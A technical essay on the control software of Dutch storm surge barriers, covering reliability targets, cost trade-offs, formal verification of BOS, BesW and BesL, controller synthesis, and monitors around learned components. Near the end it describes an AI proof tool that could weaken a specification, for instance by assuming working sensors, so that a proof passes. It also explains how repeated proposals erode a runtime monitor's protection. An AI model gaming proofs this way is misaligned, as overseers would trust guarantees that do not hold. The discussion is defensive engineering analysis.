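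Needless closures can also do more total damage than missed ones, even if each does far less. In the earlier example of the threshold rule, a wrong hold caused a loss of 1,000 units and a wrong act a loss of 10. With 0.1 demands a year and a PFD of 1/100, wrong holds cause an average loss of 1 unit a year. With 0.7 needless closures a year, wrong acts cause an average loss of 7 units. To keep this loss no higher than the loss from wrong holds, an engineer would have to limit wrong acts to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

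This limit must also allow the needless closures that a correctly set threshold produces. Otherwise the engineers can meet the limit only by raising the threshold, which causes more wrong holds.

Engineers can calculate in advance how many needless closures a rule will produce. With Mooyaart's values for sea levels, forecast error and the closing level (3.1 metres), faultless software would close the Maeslant barrier about 0.056 times a year, or once in 18 years. This is roughly in line with the real barrier, which closed automatically at the normal level once in its first 26 years. The number of these closures that count as needless depends on the water level at which a demand is defined to begin, even though the barrier behaves the same way whichever level is chosen. If a demand begins at 3.0 metres, about one in five would be needless, a wrong-act rate of 0.011 a year. If it begins at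 3.6 metres, more than four in five would be, a rate of 0.046 a year.

Software faults, broken sensors and human mistakes add to that number, but they should have a separate limit because they do a different kind of harm. A forecast error typically closes the barrier on a stormy night when the water almost reaches the closing level, whereas a fault can close it on a calm afternoon, when nobody has warned the ships.

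Too many closures are already a problem at Ramspol, an inland Dutch barrier that closes several times a year. According to Rijkswaterstaat, its managers are looking into different closing levels because unwanted summer closures put too much strain on the operating teams.

### BOS's two targets

BOS had to meet two targets, both for wrong holds. Chaudron and colleagues report that the chance of failing to close the barrier had to be below 10⁻⁴ and the chance of failing to open it below 10⁻⁵. The closing target is in the band for SIL 4, the standard's highest level, and the opening target is stricter than that band.

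Opening got the stricter target because Rotterdam can lose the whole barrier if the gates stay shut. A failure to close exposes the city to one storm, but losing the barrier would expose it to every storm until it had a new one. The present barrier took eight years to build and, by Mooyaart's figures, cost €640 million in 2011 prices. Over eight years without a barrier, the sea has about an 8 percent chance of passing the dikes' critical level at least once.

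The barrier also has to open more often than it has to close for a storm, because it must reopen after every closure, including trials. With one trial closure a year and a storm closure about every 16 years, it must reopen 1.06 times a year on average. If BOS only just met both targets and also directed the trials, it would fail to close for a storm about once in 160,000 years and fail to reopen about once in 94,000 years, even though the target for reopening is ten times stricter. After a trial in calm weather, the operators would usually have time to step in. But the barrier must also reopen after each needless closure, so wrong acts increase the risk of this kind of wrong hold.

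### The law covers the whole barrier

Dutch law limits the chance that a storm surge barrier will fail to close on any one occasion when it needs to. Rijkswaterstaat lists a limit of 1/100 for the Maeslant barrier and for Ramspol, 1/200 for the Hollandsche IJssel barrier near Rotterdam, and 1/10 for the Hartel barrier. A separate limit covers the chance that a closed barrier fails to hold back the water, for instance because it collapses. For the Maeslant barrier, this limit is 1/30,000 a year.

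BOS's closing target is a hundred times stricter than the legal limit for the Maeslant barrier because it covers much less. The legal limit applies to everything that a closure needs, including BOS, BesW, BesL, the power supply, the pumps, the gates and the staff. If each of these can prevent a closure on its own, their failure probabilities roughly add up. A BOS that just met its target would use 1 percent of the total allowance, leaving 99 percent for everything else. Quoting 10⁻⁴ as the failure probability of the barrier therefore makes it look up to a hundred times more reliable than the law requires. BOS also commands the Hartel barrier, as Adviescollege ICT-toetsing notes, so the same software serves two barriers whose legal limits differ by a factor of ten.

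The Maeslant barrier's designers worked to a stricter limit of 1/1,000 for the whole barrier, but a later recalculation showed it was far less reliable than that. Mooyaart reports that Rijkswaterstaat then found that a limit of 1/100 would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of the dikes inland, so it adopted the looser limit. The barrier's target thus depended partly on the strength of the defences behind it.

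Forecast errors fall into a gap between the two scopes. Chaudron and colleagues describe BOS's closing target as the chance of not closing when closure is "deemed necessary". Read strictly, that excludes floods that BOS failed to predict. In Mooyaart's simulation, forecast errors leave the gates open in about one in 1,000 of the storms that reach the critical level, ten times the failure rate that BOS's target allows. A software target should therefore state whether a bad forecast counts as a failure and, if not, who has to limit such errors.

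A single PFD also works only if the action either succeeds or fails as a whole. The Eastern Scheldt barrier has 62 gates, and the harm depends on how many stay open and where. Its managers use a model that combines all these cases and calculates the water levels inland. According to Rijkswaterstaat, they agreed with the local water managers that these levels may be at most 10 centimetres higher than with a perfectly working barrier.

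The law sets no limit for failing to reopen. The hydraulic models that engineers use to assess the dikes don't explicitly include this failure either, so they assume that the barrier always opens. Rijkswaterstaat's evaluation recommends studying how much non-opening matters, starting with the Volkerak locks and the Haringvliet dam, and setting requirements wherever it affects flood safety. The evaluation adds that the barriers' managers have information about how reliably the Maeslant barrier opens and use it in their work. But they have no limit to test it against.

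Mooyaart's simulation gives a reason to include the Maeslant barrier in such a study. River water collecting behind the closed gates caused about 14 percent of the dangerous water levels, even though the simulation did not include failures to reopen. If the gates stayed shut for longer, more water would collect behind them.

### What a stricter target is worth

A target based on tolerable harm leaves out the cost of meeting it. If a small expense would make the barrier ten times more reliable, it may be worth paying even though the barrier already meets the legal limit. Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues (2023), in *Economic optimization of coastal flood defence systems*, built a model that compares these costs. It extends a well-known 1956 model by the mathematician David van Dantzig, who calculated how high a dike should be. The best plan minimises

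total cost = cost of the barrier + cost of raising dikes + expected flood damage.

The expected flood damage is the yearly chance of a flood times the damage it would do, added up over a hundred years. In the model, future damage is discounted at an interest rate of 5.5 percent, the damage per flood grows by 2 percent a year with the economy, and floods become more frequent as the sea rises. For the Maeslant barrier's region, Mooyaart's thesis gives an expected damage of €42 billion with neither a barrier nor higher dikes. With a barrier, the remaining expected damage is proportional to the barrier's PFD.

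The thesis compares three versions of the barrier. The cheapest has no backup systems. The second has backups for the power supply, the control system and the decision system, much like the real barrier. The third adds a second set of gates. Multiplying €42 billion by each PFD gives the remaining damage:

| Version | Cost (€ million) | PFD | Remaining damage (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
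| No backups | 810 | 4% | 1,680 | 2,490 |
| Backups | 900 | 1.1% | 460 | 1,360 |
| Double barrier | 1,800 | 0.08% | 30 | 1,830 |

The barrier with backups has the lowest total cost, so a target of about 1/100 is the best of the three at today's sea level. Raising the dikes without building a barrier would cost about €3.5 billion in total, including the remaining damage.

The second set of gates costs an extra €900 million and prevents about €430 million in damage, so it is not yet worth building. But the damage it prevents grows in proportion to the flood risk, so the benefit equals the cost if the risk rises by a factor of 2.1. A sea-level rise of 25 centimetres is enough, since under Mooyaart's sea-level distribution it makes every extreme water level about 2.15 times more frequent. The best PFD then drops from 1.1 percent to 0.08 percent, so a two- to threefold increase in risk can justify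 a target more than ten times stricter.

The target jumps this far because the model has no option between one barrier and two. If engineers could buy reliability in small steps, and each halving of the PFD cost the same, doubling the risk would only halve the best PFD. Mooyaart considers such intermediate improvements the most promising, for example better equipment, better test procedures and better-trained staff. But the best target depends heavily on their costs, which are poorly known.

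It also depends on how much of the region benefits. In a 2023 study, Rijkswaterstaat used more detailed hydraulic models and found that a more reliable barrier would help a shorter stretch of dikes. Making floods ten times rarer by raising those dikes would cost €400 million, not the €1.58 billion that Mooyaart had assumed. At that price, higher dikes are a better investment than a second set of gates. Mooyaart accepts that the stretch is shorter but doubts the study's assumption that the dikes would still need raising after every improvement to the barrier. In some places, the second set of gates would make floods fifty times rarer, which would leave little reason to raise the dikes as well.

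Both calculations cover only failures to close. The model's total has no term for needless closures, but an engineer could add one by multiplying the wrong-act rate by the cost of each closure. That term would matter most for improvements that change the decision to close. For example, a lower closing level reduces missed storms but stops more ships, while a second set of gates doesn't change the number of false alarms.

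A much stricter target doesn't always require a new barrier. Rijkswaterstaat is adapting parts of the Hollandsche IJssel barrier, including the emergency controls and the machinery that moves the gates, to reduce the chance of a failed closure from 1/200 to 1/1,500. The aim is to reach 1/2,000 towards 2050.

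## Write the control software from a formal specification

Software that must meet a target like BOS's, fewer than one failed closure in 10,000, can contain hardly any serious design errors. Engineers can find many such errors before programming starts by writing a *formal specification*, which describes the required behaviour in a mathematical language that allows only one reading. The builders of BOS did this in the 1990s. Later researchers examined parts of the barrier's software with more powerful tools and found errors the builders had missed.

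The closing rule is a simple example. Let R and D be the predicted water levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht, in metres. The rule is then

close ⇔ (R > 3.00) ∨ (D > 2.90),

where ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". Nobody can misread this as requiring both levels, or as including a forecast of exactly 3.00 metres. The formula also exposes a gap, because it gives no answer when R is 2.80 metres and the forecast for Dordrecht is missing.

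### How the BOS team worked

The software company CMG built BOS for a fixed price and to a fixed deadline, with engineers who had hardly any experience of formal methods. They started from a description in ordinary language and diagrams. Chaudron and colleagues list the risks that worried them most. BOS runs many processes at the same time, and these could block one another or use bad data. The description might leave out unusual situations, especially the handling of errors, and the connections between the parts might be incomplete.

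The team used two formal languages. They used Z, which builds on set theory and logic, to describe what each function does with its data. They used Promela, a language for processes that exchange messages, to describe the order of events. The team chose them for practical reasons. Promela resembles the programming language C, and a free program called Spin could check Promela models. Z looked easier to learn than its main rival, and some team members already knew it. Because the tools were free, the engineers could also experiment without persuading a manager to pay.

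A Z specification consists of short blocks called schemas. Each schema gives a function's inputs and outputs, the conditions that must hold, and the result. *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, shows a simplified schema for sending a command to the barrier. The command's name must be on a list of permitted names, and a blocking condition must be false. If both requirements are met, the schema defines the message that is sent. A programmer can write code from this schema, and a tester can check whether the program rejects a name that isn't on the list.

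The Z notation gave the engineers so much freedom that at first they could barely understand one another's specifications. They spent a long time agreeing on a house style that suited designers, programmers, testers and reviewers. After that, the testers could write their tests while the programmers were still writing the code, because both worked from the same specification.

The team didn't treat every part of BOS equally formally. It distinguished four levels and chose among them by how critical a part was:

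| Level | What the engineers did | Where they did it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added formal notes to a description in ordinary language | Less critical parts, such as the operators' screens |
| 2 | Wrote a complete formal specification | Most modules |
| 3 | Also reasoned informally about that specification | Some modules, including critical ones |
| 4 | Also derived properties mathematically, sometimes with software | Very small parts of the design, in process scheduling and outside communication |

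After three years and about 25 person-years of work, the team had 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of code in a safer subset of C++. It delivered BOS on time and within budget.

### Most errors surfaced during the writing

Spin is a *model checker*, a program that checks whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. It begins in the starting state, tries every step that any process could take next, and does the same from each new state it finds. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it prints the steps that led there as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds for the whole model.

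The BOS team used Spin to look for deadlock and livelock. In a deadlock, processes wait for one another forever, for example if BOS is waiting for a confirmation from BesW while BesW is waiting for the next order from BOS. In a livelock, processes keep exchanging messages without making progress. Either could leave the gates open during a storm. *Experience using Spin and Promela* (Kars, 1995) describes how the team checked BOS's communication with the outside world in particular. Spin helped find significant errors in the early designs, and the later models had no deadlocks or livelocks.

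These checks covered only part of BOS. Each added process multiplies the number of possible states, so ten processes with ten states each have ten billion combinations. This *state-space explosion* was the main obstacle to using Spin more widely. For Z, the team had only a program that checked grammar and data types, so engineers had to look for missing cases by hand. Programmers then wrote the C++ by hand from the specification, and nobody completely proved any of it correct.

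Even so, much of the benefit came before anyone had proved anything, because the engineers found more errors while writing the formal specification than while validating it afterwards. To specify a function formally, an engineer has to decide what it does in every case, and the description in ordinary language often left some cases undecided.

Most project members believed that formal methods had made BOS better at roughly the same cost. This is fairly weak evidence, because it comes from interviews with the people who did the work, and nobody built a second BOS without formal methods for comparison. The location of the faults is more informative, since most problems turned up in modules the team had not specified formally, or had specified poorly because of time pressure.

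Goorden and colleagues report that the team never formalised the BOS script, the module that contains the rules for when and how to operate the barrier. The functions that the script calls had Z specifications, but engineers wrote the rules connecting them in ordinary language. The most formal work therefore went into ensuring that BOS could schedule its processes and communicate, and less into whether it would give the right order at the right time.

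### Proving one component correct

One function the script calls, "Determine Excessive Water Level" (DEW), checks whether the predicted water level is too high. Beers and colleagues mention that researchers later compared its code with its Z specification. The researchers, from Radboud University Nijmegen, used PVS, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks them, and published their results in 2010.

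DEW receives water-level forecasts for Rotterdam, Dordrecht and the nearby town of Spijkenisse, covering the next 24 hours in ten-minute steps. It reports whether any level is above the maximum for its location, and the time of the first *critical excess*, which is a level that is above the maximum and at least as high 20 minutes later. Only a critical excess leads to a closure.

The researchers translated the specification and about 800 lines of C++ into PVS by hand, then tried to prove that both give the same answer for every possible input. They found three discrepancies. In one, the specification had DEW report high water anywhere in the forecast, while the code checked only the period the script had requested. In another, the specification allowed several forecasts for the same location and model run, while the code relied on there being only one. In both cases the code seemed better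 than the specification, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the programmer had noticed the flaws or had been lucky.

The third discrepancy was an error in the code. The program compared each level with the one 20 minutes later, so it stopped two entries before the end of every forecast and failed to report high water in those entries. After correcting all three discrepancies in their model, the researchers used about 2,000 proof commands to prove that the code and specification agreed.

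They then examined whether the specification itself was sensible. They wrote other plausible definitions of a critical excess, for instance that the water stays above the maximum for a certain time, and used PVS to look for forecasts on which the definitions disagreed. One kind of disagreement was a surge that rises fast and falls slowly. Suppose the maximum is 3.00 metres and the forecast, in ten-minute steps, is

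2.90, 3.30, 3.25, 3.20, 3.15, 3.10, 3.05, 2.95, 2.90.

The water is above the maximum for about an hour. But each level above 3.00 is higher than the level 20 minutes later, so DEW detects no critical excess and the gates stay open. If the water rises, drops and rises again, DEW can detect the critical excess too late.

Experts on the barrier agreed that DEW would behave wrongly in such cases but thought harm was very unlikely, because the delays are short compared with the time needed to detect a storm and prepare a closure. The ministry later told the researchers that it had fixed the problems. The proof that the code matches the specification could not have revealed these problems, because both contained the same definition.

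The researchers also found that DEW could overlook a danger when data were missing. If it had no maximum level for one location and found no high water at the others, it reported no problem instead of raising an alarm. The experts answered that the script never calls DEW this way. DEW is therefore safe only as long as the script stays the same, which a future programmer would need to know.

### Safety and liveness

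A specification for the barrier needs two kinds of property, because each prevents a different error. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens.

Let H mean that the forecast is above the closing level, C that BOS orders the gates to close, and K that the gates are closed. The symbol □ means "at all times", ◇ means "now or at some later time", and → means "if ... then". A safety property for the barrier is

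□(C → H).

In words, BOS never orders the gates to close unless the forecast is above the closing level. A liveness property is

□(H → ◇K).

Whenever the forecast is above the closing level, the gates are closed sooner or later.

A system that never closes the barrier, such as a computer with no power supply, satisfies the safety property. C is then always false, so the formula is always true. Proving only that BOS never closes the barrier needlessly therefore doesn't show that it will close the barrier when needed. The liveness property has the opposite weakness, because a barrier that is always closed satisfies it.

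Even together, the two properties leave a loophole. If the gates are closed from the beginning, BOS never has to order a closure, and both formulas hold while the port stays shut. The specification also has to require reopening:

□((K ∧ ¬H) → ◇¬K),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Whenever the gates are closed and the forecast is no longer above the closing level, they open sooner or later.

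"Sooner or later" is still too weak, since gates that close a week after the flood would satisfy the liveness property. Engineers have to add a deadline, such as closing the gates before the water reaches a certain level, and an exception for when the forecast drops before the gates move. With a deadline, the requirement technically becomes a safety property, because any violation is visible once the deadline passes.

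Real specifications can set stricter conditions for one action than for another. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (Groote and Volk, 2025) models the software of the Princess Marijke complex, which has two locks and a flood barrier between the Rhine and the Amsterdam-Rhine Canal. A human operator gives the orders, and the software carries them out only under certain conditions. It must set the ships' traffic lights to red before opening or closing the barrier. Before opening, it must also confirm through sensors that the lights are red. It doesn't make this check before closing, because a broken bulb could then keep the barrier open and let the land behind it flood.

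One of Groote and Volk's liveness requirements is that the operator can always close the barrier, whatever values the sensors report. The operator may first have to turn the lights red and end an emergency stop, but nothing else may prevent the barrier from being closed. They proved this and 52 other requirements for a model of 374 lines with 1.6 × 10¹⁵ states. Each proof took between 4 minutes and 31 hours. The proofs cover the software's order to the barrier's motor, but the motor can still break down.

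### The models of BesL and BesW

Rijkswaterstaat has become interested in formal methods again because the Maeslant barrier's control software needs replacing. According to Interreg North Sea, a European funding programme, the agency wants software whose reliability it can demonstrate and projects with predictable timelines and budgets. Researchers have modelled two of the existing systems in mCRL2, a language and toolset for checking processes that run side by side.

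In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher modelled BesL, the software that drives the machines that push and pull the gates. The model followed a description of more than 500 pages and included faults such as broken sensors. Visscher took 17 properties to check from Rijkswaterstaat's documents. Beers and colleagues, who date this work to May 2023, report that four were false because of errors in the description. The researchers could not check some others because the model had too many states.

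Beers and colleagues then modelled BesW, which runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. They worked from a design document with 15,000 lines of low-level code, which Rijkswaterstaat treats as authoritative although nobody had formally checked it. The mCRL2 model has about 5,000 lines and 4.98 × 10¹⁴ states. On a computer with 1.5 terabytes of memory, the tools checked each property within forty minutes.

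While writing the model, the researchers found a fault in the design. If some pumps break down, BesW can switch on more pumps than the electricity budget allows. A trial closure with working pumps would not reveal this. As with BOS, the error was found because someone had to describe the behaviour precisely.

The team checked 40 properties and learned more from the four that were not valid on the first check than from the 36 that were. The 36 valid results are reassuring, but many of the properties came from the same document as the model, so to some extent the agreement shows only that the team translated the document consistently.

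Three properties became valid after the researchers rephrased them. Experts had deliberately left a condition out of one of these, a property about the catch on the dock door, to see whether model checking would reveal the omission, and it did. The missing condition was that the catch fastens only when switches show the door to be closed. Planting an error is a good way to test a verification team, although a single one gives little idea of how many others the team would find.

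Another rephrased property concerned the step in which BesW brings the water in the dock to the level of the river. Under the requirement the researchers had received, this step ends once at least two gates in the dock door are open. In the model, it ends when the levels are equal or a timer runs out, so the researchers changed the property to match. This may well be right, since a timer prevents a faulty sensor from delaying a closure indefinitely, but it also allows the step to end while the levels still differ. When a property and a model disagree, either can be wrong, and someone who knows the barrier has to decide which to change.

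The researchers could not repair the fortieth property, which required the dock pumps to stay off while the gate was out of position. It turned out to come from an older specification that no longer applied.

One of the 36 valid properties has the same weakness as "never close needlessly". While a gate sinks, BesW is supposed to change a spring setting on the locomobile once the gate is less than 3.5 metres above the riverbed. The formula the researchers checked requires only that *if* BesW changes the setting at that point, it chooses the right one. Beers and colleagues acknowledge that the formula differs from the intended behaviour and consider this defensible because their model does change the setting. But a future program could satisfy the same formula without ever changing it.

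### Deriving the controller from its requirements

In the BOS project, people wrote the program and then checked it for errors. Engineers can instead write only the requirements and have a computer construct the controller from them. This method, *supervisory control synthesis*, needs one model of everything the equipment could do and another of what it must never do. It distinguishes events the controller can prevent, such as starting a pump, from events it can't, such as a sensor signal.

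The synthesis program combines the models and removes every state that breaks a requirement. It also removes states from which an event the controller cannot prevent would lead to a forbidden state, and states from which the system could no longer complete its task. It repeats this until no such states remain. The resulting controller meets all the stated requirements and forbids no more than necessary.

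Goorden and colleagues tried generating a controller from a formal specification for part of the BOS script. Rijkswaterstaat needed an alternative to the original methods because its contractors had too few people left who understood Z and Promela. The team wrote 19 models of components and 95 requirements, and a synthesis program used them to generate a controller with about 8 million states in a couple of seconds. To avoid another loss of knowledge, the team documented every part of the model in plain text, mathematical notation and the program's input language.

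The hard part was finding the requirements. The old documents mostly listed steps: send a message to the harbour control centre, raise the water in the docks, open the dock doors. Synthesis needs the reason for each step's place in the order. The dock doors can't open until the water is raised, because the gates have to float first. The researchers initially required the harbour to confirm the message before BOS raised the water. The barrier's experts corrected them, explaining that BOS should give a warning and carry on if no confirmation arrives in time. Synthesis from the first version would have produced a controller that met its specification but could leave Rotterdam open to the sea if the harbour didn't reply.

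A synthesised controller may do anything that no requirement forbids, so a missing requirement can do as much harm as a wrong one. An earlier team synthesised a controller for the Princess Marijke complex but forgot to require that the barrier stay still during an emergency stop. Their controller could therefore start the barrier's engines in emergency mode. Their simulations didn't reveal the error, and they learned of it only when Groote and Volk pointed it out.

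Synthesis is also better at preventing wrong acts than wrong holds, because it blocks forbidden events but doesn't force useful ones. It guarantees only that the system can always complete its task. If the designers count gates resting in their docks as a completed task, a barrier that never moves meets that guarantee. Engineers still have to check separately that the controller closes the gates when it should.

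The method can handle large systems. In *STORM_SAFE Formal Methods*, Volk, Goorden and colleagues describe a trial at the Maertenssas, a Belgian sluice with complicated rules for draining water, letting fish through and blocking high tides. The trial used 370 component models and 481 requirements, and the combined system could have up to 8 × 10¹¹³ states. The team generated code for an industrial controller and tested it with historical data, but the hardware had room for only eight gates. People also found the generated code harder to read than handwritten code. Volk and colleagues recommend model checking for requirements that the synthesis leaves out, and simulation to find wrong or missing requirements.

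### What the proofs leave out

A model has to be simpler than the real system, and each simplification can hide an error. The BesW model includes only a few representative water levels. This works if the software treats all levels between two neighbouring values alike, for example everything below the −2.4 metres at which BesW opens the gates in a dock door. If the researchers overlooked a level at which the behaviour changes, an error there could go undetected. They also left out some combinations of broken pumps and valves, and replaced signals that last for some time with single events. The proofs therefore can't reveal a signal that is too short to move a valve.

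The model also simplifies BesW's surroundings by assuming that BOS gives its orders in a logical sequence. This excludes an order to push a gate out while the dock door is shut, which the design document does not exclude. If BOS sent such an order, the proofs about BesW would no longer apply. The researchers also left out the protocol through which BOS and BesW exchange data. Two programs can each be correct under assumptions about the other and still fail together, so somebody has to prove the assumptions too.

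A proof about a model, even a complete one, may not hold for the program. The BesW proofs are about a description from which someone may build new software, and a programmer can still make a mistake like the one in DEW. The DEW proof was about a manual translation of existing code, in which whole numbers could grow without limit, whereas a computer stores them in a fixed number of bits. This difference probably doesn't matter for water levels, but a proof with ideal numbers would have missed the rounding error in the Patriot's clock at Dhahran.

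None of these proofs shows that the forecast is right, because they cover only what the software does after it receives the forecast. A fully verified program with Venice's trigger of 130 centimetres would still have let the city flood on 8 December 2020.

Proofs of this kind also don't produce a failure probability. A property is either true or false of a model, while BOS's targets allow for occasional failures. Volk and colleagues give an example that combines the two: an operator can order the barrier to close at any time, and it then closes with a probability of 0.9999. To prove this, engineers would need to know how often each motor and sensor fails. The proof can replace guesswork about the program's logic, but those failure rates have to come from experience with the equipment.

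### AI makes proofs cheaper

The amount of work required has been a major reason for leaving code unproved. One PhD student spent about two months on the 800 lines of DEW. At that pace, the 450,000 lines of BOS would take about 94 years of work, almost four times as much as it took to build. The real figure could be higher, because the parts of a large program affect one another.

AI tools have changed this calculation during 2025 and 2026, since they can now write specifications, programs and machine-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI tool that wrote a proof, because a separate and much simpler program, the proof checker, verifies each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. An AI tool can therefore fail a thousand times and still be useful if it succeeds once. It can also redo a proof whenever someone changes the code, which used to be so expensive that few projects attempted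 it. These proofs apply to ordinary code that an AI has written, but a decision made by a neural network needs other kinds of proof.

The proof checker only establishes that the program matches the specification. If an AI tool had written DEW and proved every line, the gates would still have stayed open for a surge that rises fast and falls slowly, because the specification allowed them to. When proofs are easy to produce, people may be more likely to overlook such errors, since they could take "proved" to cover more than it does. An AI tool might also make a difficult proof easier by weakening the specification, for instance by assuming that all sensors work. The proof would then be valid but would guarantee much less.

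Someone who understands the barrier therefore still has to read the specification, which can be difficult. Groote and Volk described the software of the Princess Marijke complex in only 374 lines, but one of the requirements they checked took a formula of more than 200 lines, mainly because it had to allow for faults. Few lock experts could confirm that such a formula means what they intended.

AI tools could make this review easier by writing several specifications from the same documents, searching for situations in which they disagree, and showing these to an expert as concrete cases, much as the Nijmegen researchers did with their alternative definitions. An engineer can judge a graph of a falling surge more easily than a page of logic. But if the same AI model writes all the versions, it may misread the documents in the same way each time, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

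Some questions have no answer in the documents. The Dutch national standard requires a lock's traffic lights to turn red when an operator presses the emergency button. Groote and Volk asked experts whether the lights may go back to green before the emergency is over. The experts replied only that this was an interesting and relevant question. An AI tool could write either rule and prove that the software follows it, but the people responsible for the lock have to choose between them.

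## Place a learned component inside the decision

A neural network might predict a storm surge better than the models BOS relies on now, and a language model could use warnings that nobody has turned into a formula. But neither follows written rules that engineers can check against a specification. Designers can partly make up for this by limiting what the learned component can set in motion on its own.

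### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level, the learned component only supplies a forecast. At the Maeslant barrier, a network could predict the water levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht while the written rule still compared them with 3.00 and 2.90 metres. Proofs about the rule and the sequence of steps would remain valid, so the design limits errors of logic, such as opening the dock doors before the gates float. A bad forecast could still close the barrier needlessly or leave it open when it should close. A forecast is also easier to test than a decision, because each of the 705 high tides a year gives a measured level to compare it with, although good results on ordinary tides are weak evidence about the worst storms.

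A learned component has more authority if it proposes the action and a simpler, verified program, the monitor, can refuse it. The monitor limits wrong acts because it can block, for example, a closure on a calm afternoon. It can't correct the component's wrong holds, because it can't supply an action that the component never proposed, and it adds a wrong hold whenever it refuses an action that was needed.

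The monitor also protects less well if the component can try again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful proposals. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten harmful proposals is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40,

and with fifty proposals it is 92 percent. A component that renewed its proposal with every new forecast would get these extra chances without any intention to cheat. Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of harmless actions from its own measurements, independently of what the component proposes. Engineers then limit the chance that this set contains even one harmful action. The limit holds however often the component tries, and even if someone replaces it with a newer version, as long as it has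 no other way to move the gates.

The component can also be one of several channels that vote. The number of votes required for action determines whether the design limits unneeded actions or missed ones, but voting does not remove errors that the channels make together. At the highest level, the component decides alone. Nothing around it limits either kind of error, so the case for trusting it depends on tests and on whatever engineers can prove about the network.

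### When no fallback is safe

Many designs with a monitor follow the *Simplex architecture*. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles and similar machines, describes it as pairing a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable backup. The backup takes over when the system approaches an unsafe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach as a practical complement to testing and proof where engineers can't fully verify a learned system.

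On a train, the backup can apply the brakes, but the barrier's gates have no safe position, so the backup must also decide whether to open or close them and can make the same two errors.

Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor can escape this problem by being cleverer. Their theorem concerns two situations that require opposite decisions but produce similar readings. Let α be the chance that the monitor approves the action where it is harmful, and β the chance that it refuses the action where it is necessary. Let δ measure how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

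α + β + δ ≥ 1.

At the barrier, the two situations could be a storm that will reach 3.6 metres and a tide that will reach only 2.9. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, δ is 0.62, so the chances of the two errors add up to at least 38 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, δ rises to 0.92 and the minimum drops to 8 percent. The minimum holds for any threshold the monitor uses, so lowering it requires better information.

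A system can often get better information by waiting. Surge forecasts usually become more accurate as a storm approaches, so a system can be designed to decide again at each new forecast instead of making a final decision a day ahead. The specification therefore needs a deadline for the decision that leaves enough time to close the gates, and a rule for what to do if there is still doubt at that point.

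Reversible first steps make this waiting less risky. Wan and colleagues point out that a system can take any action that is acceptable in both situations without determining which one it is in. At the barrier, such actions include calling the team, warning the port and letting water into the docks. During storm Pia, BOS paged the team about nineteen hours before the gates left their docks. If the storm had weakened, the team would have lost a night's sleep. But designers must check that each step is reversible, because the Patriot crews ordered to get ready ended up firing.

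A second, independent trigger can act if the learned component fails to. For example, a simple program could close the gates when the gauge at Hoek van Holland passed a fixed level and the water was still rising, whatever the network predicted. This would reduce wrong holds, but the gates would close late, when the river behind them was already high. The method suits reopening better, because the danger then is a river higher than the sea, which gauges can measure directly. The trigger would need a forecast only to check whether another dangerous tide was coming.

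*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex layout doesn't by itself establish that its components are independent. Engineers still have to check whether the components share sensors, power supplies, processors or timing. They also have to show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the backup can keep the system safe.

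### Auto GCAS ranks harm first

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths occur when an undamaged aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may have fainted during a hard turn or be concentrating on a target. Auto GCAS compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

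*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the designers' order of requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last. Experience with earlier devices explains this order. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had had six warning systems, which often annoyed pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate had not changed. Needless actions can therefore cause wrong holds later, because a system that someone has switched off misses every demand.

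Auto GCAS avoids most needless actions by waiting. At first, the computer can't distinguish a pilot who is diving on purpose from one who has fainted, but a conscious pilot will normally pull up in time. The system acts only after a conscious pilot would have done so, when it can tell the two cases apart. This works because an F-16 can recover within seconds, whereas a barrier that takes hours to close must start closing before the danger is obvious.

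Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, and Hobbs and Li gave the same totals in 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. No public count of needless activations in service seems to exist, so outsiders can't calculate a wrong-act rate. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 test project and says the system was later adjusted to make needless ones less likely.

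LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose numerical limits for a version for small civilian aircraft. They adapted most of them from the rules for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft:

| Error | Highest chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| A needless activation in cruise over mountains | 10⁻³ |
| A failure to clear the terrain | 10⁻³ |
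| A false activation that creates a danger of collision, near an airport | 10⁻⁴ |
| A false activation that creates a danger of collision, en route | 10⁻⁵ |

The table separates two kinds of wrong activation. A *nuisance activation* happens when the system works as designed but acts too early. It is irritating but rarely dangerous. An *erroneous activation* comes from a fault, such as a mountain in the wrong place on the stored map, and can steer a safe aircraft into danger. During en route flight, the limit for creating a danger is a hundred times stricter than the limit for failing to prevent a crash.

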